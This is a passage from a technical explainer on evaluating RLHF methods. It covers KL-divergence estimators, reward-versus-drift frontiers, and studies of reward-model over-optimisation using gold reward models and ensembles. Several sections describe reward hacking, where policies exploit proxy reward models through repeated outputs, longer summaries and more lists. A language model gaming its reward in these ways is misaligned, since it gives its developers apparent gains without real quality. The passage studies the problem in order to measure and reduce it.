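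Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, describes less noisy alternatives. One is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ell^2$, which is never negative but is biased. Another adds a correction to $\ell$, giving $\ell + (e^{-\ell} - 1)$, where $e^{-\ell}$ is the response's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the fine-tuned one. This ratio averages 1 over the fine-tuned policy's own responses, so the correction averages zero and introduces no bias. The correction is large when $\ell$ is low, which cancels some of the noise. Researchers now call $\ell$, $\tfrac{1}{2}\ell^2$ and the corrected version K1, K2 and K3.

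K2 and K3 work well when the policies are close together, but a frontier also includes policies that are much further apart. If $\ell$ averages 10 nats over whole responses, K2 must average at least 50. At that distance, the $e^{-\ell}$ term in K3 is close to zero for nearly every response, and its average of 1 comes from very rare responses with enormous ratios. A sample without any of these responses gives a K3 estimate about 1 nat too low, while a single one can make the estimate far too high. Applying the formulas token by token and adding up the results reduces both problems, because the ratio for a single token is usually closer to 1.

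Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, tested estimators on GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning for positive film reviews, and found that the variance of alternatives to K1 can be unbounded. Their own estimator uses the probabilities that a language model computes for every token in its vocabulary before it picks one. At each position, they calculate the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, instead of a ratio for the one token the policy picked, and then sum over positions. The only remaining randomness comes from the sampled text before each position. They prove that the estimator is unbiased and that its variance is never higher than K1's, and it gave the most stable estimates in their tests.

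This works because the drift of a whole response is the sum of the drifts at each token:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Rafailov and colleagues plotted this total. An average per token can rank policies differently. A policy that drifts 0.10 nats per token over 50 tokens has a total of 5 nats, while one that drifts 0.08 per token over 100 tokens has a total of 8. The second has drifted less per token and more per response. A total therefore grows when fine-tuning makes responses longer, even if the model's choice of each word hardly changes, and a per-token average can hide a large change spread over a long answer. The 24-token limit in the 2019 task avoided the question. Where length can vary, the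 graph should state which measure it uses and how long the responses were.

The usual measure of drift, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is the reverse KL, which averages over the fine-tuned policy's responses. The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over the reference policy's responses, so it becomes very large when fine-tuning nearly eliminates something the reference policy often produced. A policy that has lost most of its variety can therefore have a moderate reverse KL but a very large forward KL.

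### Estimators that give the right value and the wrong gradient

A biased estimate puts a point in the wrong place on the graph. Work from 2025 and 2026 describes another error, which affects training. To discourage drift, a training program needs the gradient of the KL divergence, which it uses to change the weights so that drift falls. Many programs estimate the KL divergence, add the estimate to the loss and differentiate it. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that this generally yields the wrong gradient, because changing the weights also changes which responses the policy samples, and differentiating the estimate ignores that change. They found the mistake in several open-source projects and papers. Some programs also ignore how each token affects the text that follows, so they compute only part of the gradient.

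*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) works out the consequences for each estimator at a single token:

| Estimator | Formula | Average value | Average gradient when differentiated as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | $\ell$ | Reverse KL | Zero |
| K2 | $\tfrac{1}{2}\ell^2$ | Not the KL | Gradient of the reverse KL |
| K3 | $\ell + e^{-\ell} - 1$ | Reverse KL | Gradient of the forward KL |

K1's value is correct, but its gradient is that of $\log\pi$, which averages zero over the policy's own samples, so the penalty adds noise to training and on average does nothing to restrain drift. K3 does restrain the policy, but by penalising the forward KL. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) finds that K3 gives a biased gradient both when subtracted from the reward and when added to the loss. Common implementations add K3 to the loss in GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that compares each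 response with the average of several responses to the same prompt.

Two teams can therefore both report a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ while their programs restrain the policy differently. The choice of estimator can also change the frontier of reward against KL divergence. When Amini and colleagues used their lower-variance approach to estimate the gradient as well, the resulting models appeared on that frontier more often than models trained with the standard estimator.

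A fair graph is still possible because it plots measured reward against measured drift, not $\beta$. The measurements must use fresh responses from each checkpoint. According to the documentation for PyTorch, a machine-learning library, K3 is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the policy itself. On other text it still produces a plausible positive number, but that number estimates neither direction of the KL divergence. It is easy to use the wrong text with DPO, which trains on responses collected in advance, so the log-ratios computed during training do not measure the policy's drift.

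### The best possible curve

When the true reward is known, theory gives the highest reward that any policy could earn at each level of drift. Rafailov and colleagues' derivation starts by rewriting the objective for one prompt as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*), \qquad \pi^* = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}.$$

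The policy $\pi$ appears only in the last term, which is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and lowers the objective otherwise. So the optimum is $\pi^*$, also called the "tilted" policy, and DPO is derived from this exact solution. No other policy can have the same drift as $\pi^*$ and more reward, because it would score higher on the objective. Each $\beta$ gives one point on the best possible frontier, and lowering $\beta$ from infinity towards zero traces all of it.

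The slope of this curve has a simple form. Write $R$ for the tilted policy's average reward, $K$ for its drift, and $s = 1/\beta$. Differentiating $\log Z$ with respect to $s$ gives $R$, and differentiating again gives the variance of the reward, which cannot be negative. The drift is $K = sR - \log Z$, so $dK/ds = s\,dR/ds$, and

$$\frac{dR}{dK} = \frac{1}{s} = \beta.$$

The curve rises steeply at first and flattens as $\beta$ falls. Where $\beta = 0.1$, one more nat buys about 0.1 of reward.

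Take a case where 10% of the reference policy's responses earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. Tilting makes the good responses more common without changing their proportions among themselves. To reach an average reward of $p$, it needs a drift of

$$K(p) = p\log\frac{p}{0.1} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{0.9}.$$

| Average reward | $\beta$ | Drift (reverse KL, nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
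| 0.1 | Infinite | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.15 | 2.22 | 3.82 |
| 1.0 | Approaches 0 | 2.30 | Infinite |

A perfect score requires $\log 10$, or 2.30 nats, of drift, because the policy only has to stop writing the other 90% of responses. If a trained policy reached a reward of 1 at 6 nats, the other 3.7 nats would have come from changes that didn't raise the reward, such as repeating a few phrases. The last column shows how the two directions of KL differ. The final step, from 0.99 to 1.0, barely changes the drift but makes the forward KL infinite, because the policy now never writes most of what the reference policy wrote.

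The ideal curve also helps to interpret the DPO result. PPO-GT trained on the same classifier that supplied the plotted reward, so the optimum of its objective lies on the best possible frontier, which no method can exceed. DPO's lead over PPO-GT therefore means PPO failed to reach its own optimum. Rafailov and colleagues ran their policies to convergence, but a run can stop improving before it reaches the optimum, and the gap that Ziegler and colleagues saw in 2019 mostly closed with more training. The experiment is good evidence that DPO optimised this reward more efficiently than the PPO implementations it was compared with, but it doesn't show how much of the lead a better-tuned PPO would remove.

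In practice, researchers can estimate the ideal curve only at low drift. Ziegler and colleagues sampled many continuations from the reference policy and weighted each by $e^{r/\beta}$. A weighted sample of $N$ responses can represent a drift of at most $\log N$ nats, which it reaches when one response has all the weight. Reaching 10 nats therefore takes at least 22,000 responses per prompt, and reaching 20 takes nearly 500 million. Guo and Xiong, in an introductory survey of RLHF, put the KL divergence in most published work above 20.

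### Where best-of-n belongs on the graph

Best-of-n gives one point for each value of n. Its drift formula follows from ranking the reference policy's responses by reward and giving each a percentile $u$ between 0 and 1. A random response has a uniformly distributed percentile, and the best of n has density $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence between these two distributions is

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

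which gives 1.84 nats for n = 16.

The formula is exact when no two responses tie and each is individually very rare. Otherwise it is only an upper bound, because some changes in percentile don't change the response. In the 10% example, every good response earns the same reward, so ties are everywhere. Best-of-16 returns a bad response only if all 16 are bad, so its average reward is $1 - 0.9^{16} = 0.81$. With ties broken at random, it draws from the good responses in their original proportions, which makes it a tilted policy with a true drift of 1.42 nats. The formula gives 1.84, and plotting that value would make an optimal method look inefficient. For n = 100 the formula gives 3.62 nats, although no policy that keeps those proportions can drift more than 2.30.

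Ties are likely with rewards such as pass or fail on a test. Low temperature makes repeated responses likely, and if all 16 samples are identical, the drift is zero.

### Tracing a curve without retraining

A sweep of $\beta$ needs a training run for every point. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, use the tilted policy to get the other points from a single run. If $\pi^*_\beta$ is the optimal policy for a penalty of $\beta$, the optimal policy for $\beta/\lambda$ is proportional to

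$$\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\lambda}\,\left(\pi^*_\beta\right)^{\lambda}.$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the reference policy, 1 gives the trained policy, and 2 gives the policy that training with half the penalty should produce. Computing this exactly would require a sum over all possible responses, so Liu and colleagues approximate it one token at a time. They add $\lambda$ times the trained model's logits (the raw scores that determine next-token probabilities) to $1-\lambda$ times the reference model's and sample the next token from the result.

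They checked the approximation against models retrained at each penalty. In a toy task that rewarded summaries of 40 to 50 tokens, the two approaches earned comparable rewards. For Reddit summaries, they trained one model at $\beta = 0.1$ and varied $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 10, equivalent to penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01. A larger language model judged responses to 1,000 posts, and the win rates agreed closely with those of the retrained models, even where $\lambda$ exceeded 1. The method correctly indicated that a penalty below 0.1 would do better. In other examples, large values of $\lambda$ produced incoherent text.

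Running two models doubles the time and memory needed to generate text, so Liu and colleagues suggest using the method to find a promising $\beta$ and then retraining with that value. The formula also assumes that the trained policy is optimal for its $\beta$. If PPO stopped short of the optimum, the mixtures trace a curve that passes through an imperfect policy and may lie well below the best possible frontier.

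The other shortcut mixes weights instead of logits. With $\theta_0$ for the initial weights and $\theta$ for the trained ones, the model

$$\theta_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\theta_0 + \eta\,\theta$$

moves from the initial model to the trained one as $\eta$ goes from 0 to 1. Ramé and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, use this as the last of three kinds of averaging. During training, a running average of the policy's weights serves as the reference in the KL penalty. They then merge several separately trained policies into one and interpolate between the merged model and the initial one, which traces a curve of reward against KL divergence. The procedure can start again from a model on that curve, and they report that repeating it raises the reward at a fixed KL divergence.

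An interpolated model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one. But no theorem ties a given $\eta$ to a given $\beta$, and Liu and colleagues got worse performance when they mixed weights instead of logits. With either shortcut, researchers still have to sample from each mixture and measure its reward and drift. They should also apply the same shortcut to rival methods, because an interpolated curve has many more chances to look good than four checkpoints from a rival's sweep.

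### Reading and summarising the curves

A gap between two curves is convincing only if it exceeds the spread between seeds. Many pairs of curves also cross. Suppose two methods start at zero reward. Method A rises linearly to 0.60 at 2 nats and then more slowly to 0.70 at 10 nats, while method B rises linearly to 0.90 at 10 nats. A has the higher reward until about 7.4 nats, where B overtakes it. A developer who can tolerate only 5 nats should choose A, and one who can accept 10 should choose B. The crossing point may vary by several nats from seed to seed, so it is uncertain when there are few runs.

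Curves often cover different ranges of KL divergence. If one method's points stop at 6 nats and another's begin at 4, the two can be compared only between 4 and 6. The first method may have stopped there because nobody tried a weaker penalty. Extending its curve by eye is risky, since reward under a faulty reward model can fall after rising steadily. Even where the ranges overlap, different optimisers can reach the same KL divergence but change behaviour by different amounts.

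Compute is harder to see on the graph, because methods trained for the same number of steps can use different amounts of compute. PPO generates and scores new responses at every step, while DPO reuses old ones. Best-of-16 needs no training, but it generates 16 responses for every one that a user sees. A caption should give the number of runs, checkpoints and settings for each method, along with the total compute.

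Researchers who want one number can report reward at a fixed KL divergence, which is easy to interpret if they choose the level before seeing the results. In the example, A earns more reward than B at 5 nats (0.64 to 0.45) but less at 10 (0.70 to 0.90). The area under the curve uses the whole range, so researchers don't have to choose one level, but it depends on where the range ends and includes levels of drift that no developer would use. From 0 to 10 nats, A's area is 5.8 and B's is 4.5, so a developer comparing areas would choose A even if they planned to deploy at 10 nats, where B earns more reward. Reporting reward at two or three levels fixed in advance, with the spread over seeds, would lose less information.

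Large comparisons still often rank methods without a drift axis. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs at Google. The study first selected the best runs by reward together with ROUGE-LSum, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. For the tasks with a learned reward model, it then calculated each algorithm's win rate against the supervised model on 200 prompts, using a larger model as judge. On Reddit summaries, GRPO came first with 75%, ahead of DPO at 69% and PPO at 58%.

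With 200 prompts, the standard error of the difference between GRPO and DPO is about 4.5 points if the results are treated as unpaired, so the 6-point gap could easily be chance. The judge was also right only about 70% of the time. Spangher and colleagues warn that some policies earned high rewards after collapsing into repeated outputs, and one of their sample summaries is a single word fragment repeated dozens of times. They varied the weight on the KL term for every algorithm, so measuring drift in the same runs would have produced a frontier for each one.

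## A simulated judge: measuring true reward as a reward model is optimised

Except in tasks such as sentiment, measuring true reward requires human ratings, and detecting small differences between many checkpoints takes a great many of them. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human labellers. They treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward, so they could track it at every stage while a policy optimised a weaker reward model.

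### The gold-reward method

The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT. The starting policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the response it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues kept 10,000 pairs for validation and used the other 90,000 to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

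To make the reward models comparable, the researchers shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. They expressed gold reward in standard deviations and rescaled each proxy so that its score gaps matched the gold model's preference probabilities as closely as possible.

A shortcut makes the best-of-n curve affordable. The researchers generate $N$ responses to a prompt once and sort them from lowest to highest proxy score. In a random subset of $n$ of them, the response at rank $i$ is the best with probability

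$$\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}.$$

With four responses and $n = 2$, for instance, the top response wins with probability 1/2, the second with 1/3 and the third with 1/6. Averaging the gold scores with these weights gives the expected gold reward for every $n$ up to $N$ from a single batch.

The gold model also makes mistakes. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With $n = 10$, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With $n = 100$, it picked an answer about tornadoes, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With $n = 30{,}000$, it picked an answer about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise from individual prompts, but it can't remove a mistake that the gold model makes consistently.

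Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of the method is this gap between the gold model and what people want. They add that the proxy and gold models may be substantially correlated. Both are based on GPT-3, so if they share a weakness, a policy can exploit it without lowering the gold score. The experiment may therefore understate how much over-optimisation human judges would find.

### Two formulas and their peaks

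As optimisation went on, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula described the gold curve for each method. They wrote it in terms of $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, because for small changes to a policy the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, which makes its square root behave like a distance. For best-of-n the formula is

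$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d),$$

and for reinforcement learning with PPO it is

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d).$$

Each $\alpha$ sets how quickly gold reward rises at first, and each $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. These constants are fitted to the results, and the $\beta$ values are unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient, which is also called $\beta$.

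The gold reward peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak lies at

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

(One caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but that is the peak's position.) For RL the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, which gives

$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R = \beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

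With invented coefficients of $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.16$, the best-of-n curve peaks at a height of 1.0 when $d = 2.5$, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or $n \approx 1{,}400$. With invented coefficients of $\alpha = 0.45$ and $\beta = 0.15$, the RL curve peaks at a height of 1.11 when $d = e^2 \approx 7.4$, which is a KL divergence of 54.6 nats.

| KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, RL |
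|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 6.25 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0 | 1.04 |
| 54.6 | | 1.11 (peak) |
| 100 | | 1.05 |

Both curves are fairly flat near the top, so a developer need not find the best stopping point exactly. Continuing best-of-n to 10 nats, 60% past its peak, loses only 7% of the gain. Predicting the RL peak is much harder, because its position depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, and a modest error in a fitted coefficient produces a large error in the prediction. If $\beta$ were 0.12 instead of 0.15, the peak would move from 55 nats to 245 and its height from 1.11 to 1.88.

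### How far the formulas predict

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and only then ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. The new results followed the formula closely, even though they played no part in choosing it. The test covers only a modest extra range, however, because taking sixty times as many samples raises $d$ only from 2.4 to 3.2.

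The RL formula has weaker support. When the researchers fitted it to the early part of each curve, it also predicted the later part well. But they had already seen the later parts when they chose the formula, and they had rejected an alternative because it extrapolated worse. The chosen formula's slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so they do not expect it to hold near the start of training. They also found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which looked roughly linear in $d$ but was fitted poorly by a straight line. The formulas can therefore predict the gold reward at a given drift, but not how far the proxy will overstate it.

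Larger proxies led to less over-optimisation. With PPO, the same value of $\alpha$ worked for every proxy size, and $\beta$ fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times left the gold reward unchanged, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

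Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected, though they compared only two sizes, which is too few to establish a trend. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. Gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same.

The RL formula also gives a rough estimate of what fresh labels are worth. Suppose a developer divides a run of length $d$ into $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model on new comparisons before each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold reward is

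$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta\,d\log k.$$

The last term is the benefit of collecting labels in stages. In the example above, four stages would add 1.5 to a gain of 1.1. This estimate is probably too high, because it grows without limit as the stages get shorter, and the formula is least reliable for short stages. Gao and colleagues say it can hold only up to some maximum number of stages, which they did not determine.

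### A KL penalty that worked like early stopping

Developers add a KL penalty hoping to get more true quality for a given amount of drift. Gao and colleagues tested this by training the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with several penalty coefficients against a proxy of the same size. At a given KL divergence, the penalised runs had higher proxy reward, but the gold curves overlapped. Where a penalised run's KL divergence levelled off, its gold reward was about the same as that of an unpenalised run passing the same point. The penalty therefore affected gold reward much as stopping training early would, and the extra proxy reward brought no measurable gain in quality.

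This is a serious problem for any frontier that plots proxy reward against drift. In the film-review ablation by Noukhovitch and colleagues, a larger penalty gave PPO a better frontier, but they measured reward with the same model they used in training. That improvement, too, may not have reflected any gain in true reward.

Gao and colleagues have less confidence in this result than in their others. They mostly used default PPO settings and warn that the outcome "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters". PPO also discourages each update from moving the policy far from a recent version of itself. This slows drift from the starting policy even when the explicit penalty is zero, and they could not explain why this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty did. Other changes to training can move the gold frontier, as Ackermann and colleagues later found when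 they periodically reset the reference policy.

### Comparing PPO with best-of-n

PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve a given gain, and it began to over-optimise at a higher KL divergence. Best-of-n chooses among responses sampled from the reference policy, so its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. PPO changes the policy in steps that each build on the last, and without a KL penalty its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that change in the policy may not affect the reward.

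Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare how much different methods have optimised. In the table above, RL peaks at almost nine times the KL divergence of best-of-n, but that doesn't make it nine times as resistant to over-optimisation. At 10 nats, best-of-n has already picked the response the proxy scores highest out of tens of thousands, while PPO may have only begun to exploit the proxy. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) also shows that the KL values given for best-of-n are only upper bounds, and sometimes very loose ones.

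A graph of both methods still shows which one can reach the higher gold reward, because the same gold model scores both on the same prompts. It also shows which method gets more gold reward at a given drift, which matters to a developer who has a reason to limit drift itself, such as a measured loss of other abilities. But the drift at which each method's gold reward peaks is weak evidence of which method is safer.

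Gao and colleagues also tried proxy reward as the horizontal axis, because both methods optimise it directly. PPO and best-of-n then looked much more alike. At first PPO needed a larger rise in proxy reward to produce the same gold reward, but it later reached a higher peak. This axis shows how much of a reported gain is real. However, it works only when the methods optimise the same reward model, and it leaves out any damage that neither the proxy nor the gold reward model measures.

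KL divergence is a more dependable axis when the optimiser stays the same and only the reward model changes. Most tests of better reward models have used it this way.

### Why noise alone cannot make the gold reward fall

Some shortfall between proxy and gold reward is unavoidable. Suppose the proxy score $\hat X$ is the gold reward $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, and both are normally distributed. Picking responses with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. The expected gold reward at a given proxy score is a straight line with slope $\mathrm{Cov}(X,\hat X)/\mathrm{Var}(\hat X)$, and because the error is independent of $X$, the covariance is just $\mathrm{Var}(X)$. So

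$$\text{gold gain} = \text{proxy gain}\times\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the gold reward has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 0.5, a proxy gain of 3 brings a gold gain of 2. This effect is called regressional Goodhart. Similarly, a student with the top mark on one test tends to do a little less well on the next.

The fraction is always positive and doesn't change as the proxy score rises. Even with very noisy scores, any further gain in proxy reward brings some gain in gold reward, so the curve can be shallow but can never turn down. Gao and colleagues did see it turn down, which they attribute mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy's errors get worse as optimisation reaches responses unlike its training data. On their reading, regressional Goodhart lowers $\alpha$ and extremal Goodhart accounts for most of $\beta$. Staged labelling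 fits this reading because it reduces the loss from $\beta$ without changing $\alpha$.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the argument depends on the shape of the noise. An error is heavy-tailed if extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. If the error exceeds a large number $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, a policy that raises this probability to $1/t$ adds about 1 to its average proxy reward. At $t = 1{,}000$ this increases the KL divergence by only 0.006 nats, and the increase approaches zero as $t$ grows. If the probability had been $e^{-t}$, the same gain would have required about 1 nat. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can therefore earn unlimited proxy reward with almost no drift and be no better than the reference policy, and a KL penalty does little to prevent this. For independent light-tailed errors, they prove that weakening the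 penalty can raise true quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound.

Real reward models seem to fall into the safer, light-tailed case. Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token strings that would score highly. The best one was so improbable that using it for 1% of responses would have added 13 nats of KL divergence while raising the average reward by only about 0.02. Heavy tails are therefore an unlikely cause of the fall in gold reward, at least for reward models like this one. Errors that depend on the response are a more plausible cause, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their independence assumption seems to fail in practice.

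### Ensembles of reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, it should be harder for a policy to exploit several of them than one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using the gold-reward method on open models. The gold reward model had seven billion parameters and the policy had 1.4 billion. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labellers. Each ensemble had five proxy reward models, which started from the same pretrained model, trained on the same data and differed only in the random seed.

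The researchers combined the five scores by taking their mean, their minimum, or their mean minus a multiple of their variance. Suppose the proxies give one response scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and give another response five scores of 2. The mean is 2 for both. The minimum is 1 for the first response and 2 for the second. With a weight of 0.5 on the variance, the first response gets $2 - 0.5\times 4 = 0$ and the second still gets 2. The minimum and the variance penalty therefore mark down a response that gets a high score from only one faulty proxy, while the mean does not.

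For best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, or a KL divergence of 8.4 nats, ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies achieved a higher final gold reward than a single proxy, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Using the ensemble's mean score led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy, but using its minimum score or penalising variance did not. With PPO and no KL penalty, these last two methods reduced the fall in gold reward but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped the fall without a noticeable loss of reward, whereas a single proxy needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which reduced the reward considerably.

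A 75% improvement in average gold reward is a smaller change for the user than it sounds. When Coste and colleagues compared responses prompt by prompt in the noisy best-of-n setting, the variance-penalised ensemble's response had a higher gold score than a single proxy's in only 58% of cases.

The horizontal axis of their PPO graphs overstates large drifts, because they estimated drift with K2, which is half the squared log-ratio. If they applied it to whole responses, as their formula suggests, a plotted value of 150 nats means a true KL divergence of at most 17 nats. This doesn't affect the heights of the curves, but their horizontal positions can't be compared directly with KL values from other papers.

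Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion with human preference data. They suspected that five reward models built on the same pretrained model would share too many mistakes. So they pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, from different random seeds at each of three sizes, and fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task. Models of the same size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but their scores diverged under optimisation. When the largest reward models each picked the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post, their own average score rose by 2.2. The gain was 2.0 when other reward models from the same pretraining scored the chosen summaries, and only 1.7 when reward models from different pretraining did.

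To draw their curves of reward against KL divergence, Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate PPO policy roughly to convergence at each penalty, and they criticise Coste and colleagues for using the checkpoints of a run instead. A larger T5 reward model served as the judge. When the smallest reward models guided a dialogue assistant, the judge gave these average rewards:

| KL penalty | Single reward model | Mean of five, same pretraining | Mean of five, different pretraining |
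|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The choice of reward model hardly matters at the strongest penalty. As the penalty weakens and the policies drift further, the single model fails first, followed by the ensemble with shared pretraining. The more varied ensemble does best, but its reward also falls at the weakest penalty. With the largest reward models, both kinds of ensemble still improve at a penalty of 0.01. But the judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may share some of their errors. Evaluation with a separate language model, not trained on that data, showed more reward hacking.

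The policies also picked up habits that every member of the ensemble rewarded. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. The share rose to roughly 50% after PPO against the full ensemble, and also after PPO against three of its five members individually. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. A variance penalty can't help in such cases because it depends on disagreement between the reward models. Far from the training data, they may all extend the same mistaken pattern and give very similar scores.

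The two studies are compatible. Coste and colleagues took their labels from a gold model and flipped some at random, and ensembles handle random errors best. Human preference data also contains patterns that every reward model can misread in the same way. Later methods have mainly reduced the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several, including putting multiple scoring heads on one shared network and averaging the weights of several reward models. Methods that share one network avoid pretraining several, but they lose the variety that helped most in the T5 experiments.

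Taking the minimum or the median can also mislead, because each reward model's scores for a prompt may all be shifted by a constant specific to that model. The lowest of five scores could come from the model with the lowest constant, whatever the response. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a training term that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

### How much drift the data can support

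Gao and colleagues had no clean law for how much additional comparisons raise the gold reward. The ceiling that Aouad and colleagues derived in September 2026 supplies one. It grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence.

The proof sets two separate limits on the gain. The first comes from drift. Suppose gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the reference policy chooses without any knowledge of them. A standard inequality linking averages to KL divergence then says that for any positive $t$,

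$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This accounts for the square root of KL divergence in the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves.

The other limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which only a fraction $p$ suit the prompt at hand. The data give the policy no information about any other response, so choosing one brings no gain on average. At best, the policy picks the top response among roughly $2pM$ candidates, and the highest of $m$ normal draws exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ on average. Both limits apply, so the smaller one bounds the gain.

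Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the ceiling. Comparing every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses once uses all $M$ comparisons and, if the labels contain no noise, ranks all the responses. For large budgets, choosing the top-ranked suitable response then achieves at least $1/\sqrt{2}$ (about 71%) of the maximum.

The law suggests how to set a drift budget. If 1% of responses suit a prompt, 600 comparisons can support about 2.6 nats of useful drift, and 300,000 can support about 8.7. This 500-fold increase in data raises the maximum gain from 2.3 to 4.2 standard deviations.

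The gold model was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site, sampled 600 responses to each and paired them off, which gave 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with each proxy. They repeated this for the tilted policy, which they approximated by reweighting the same responses. They did not train a policy or collect human labels.

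With noiseless labels, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97–99% of the variation in peak gold reward ($R^2$) at every proxy size. When the researchers drew labels at random according to the gap in gold reward, so that about a third differed from the noiseless ones, the figure was 95–96%. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the alternatives compared as follows under best-of-n:

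| Function of $M$ | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

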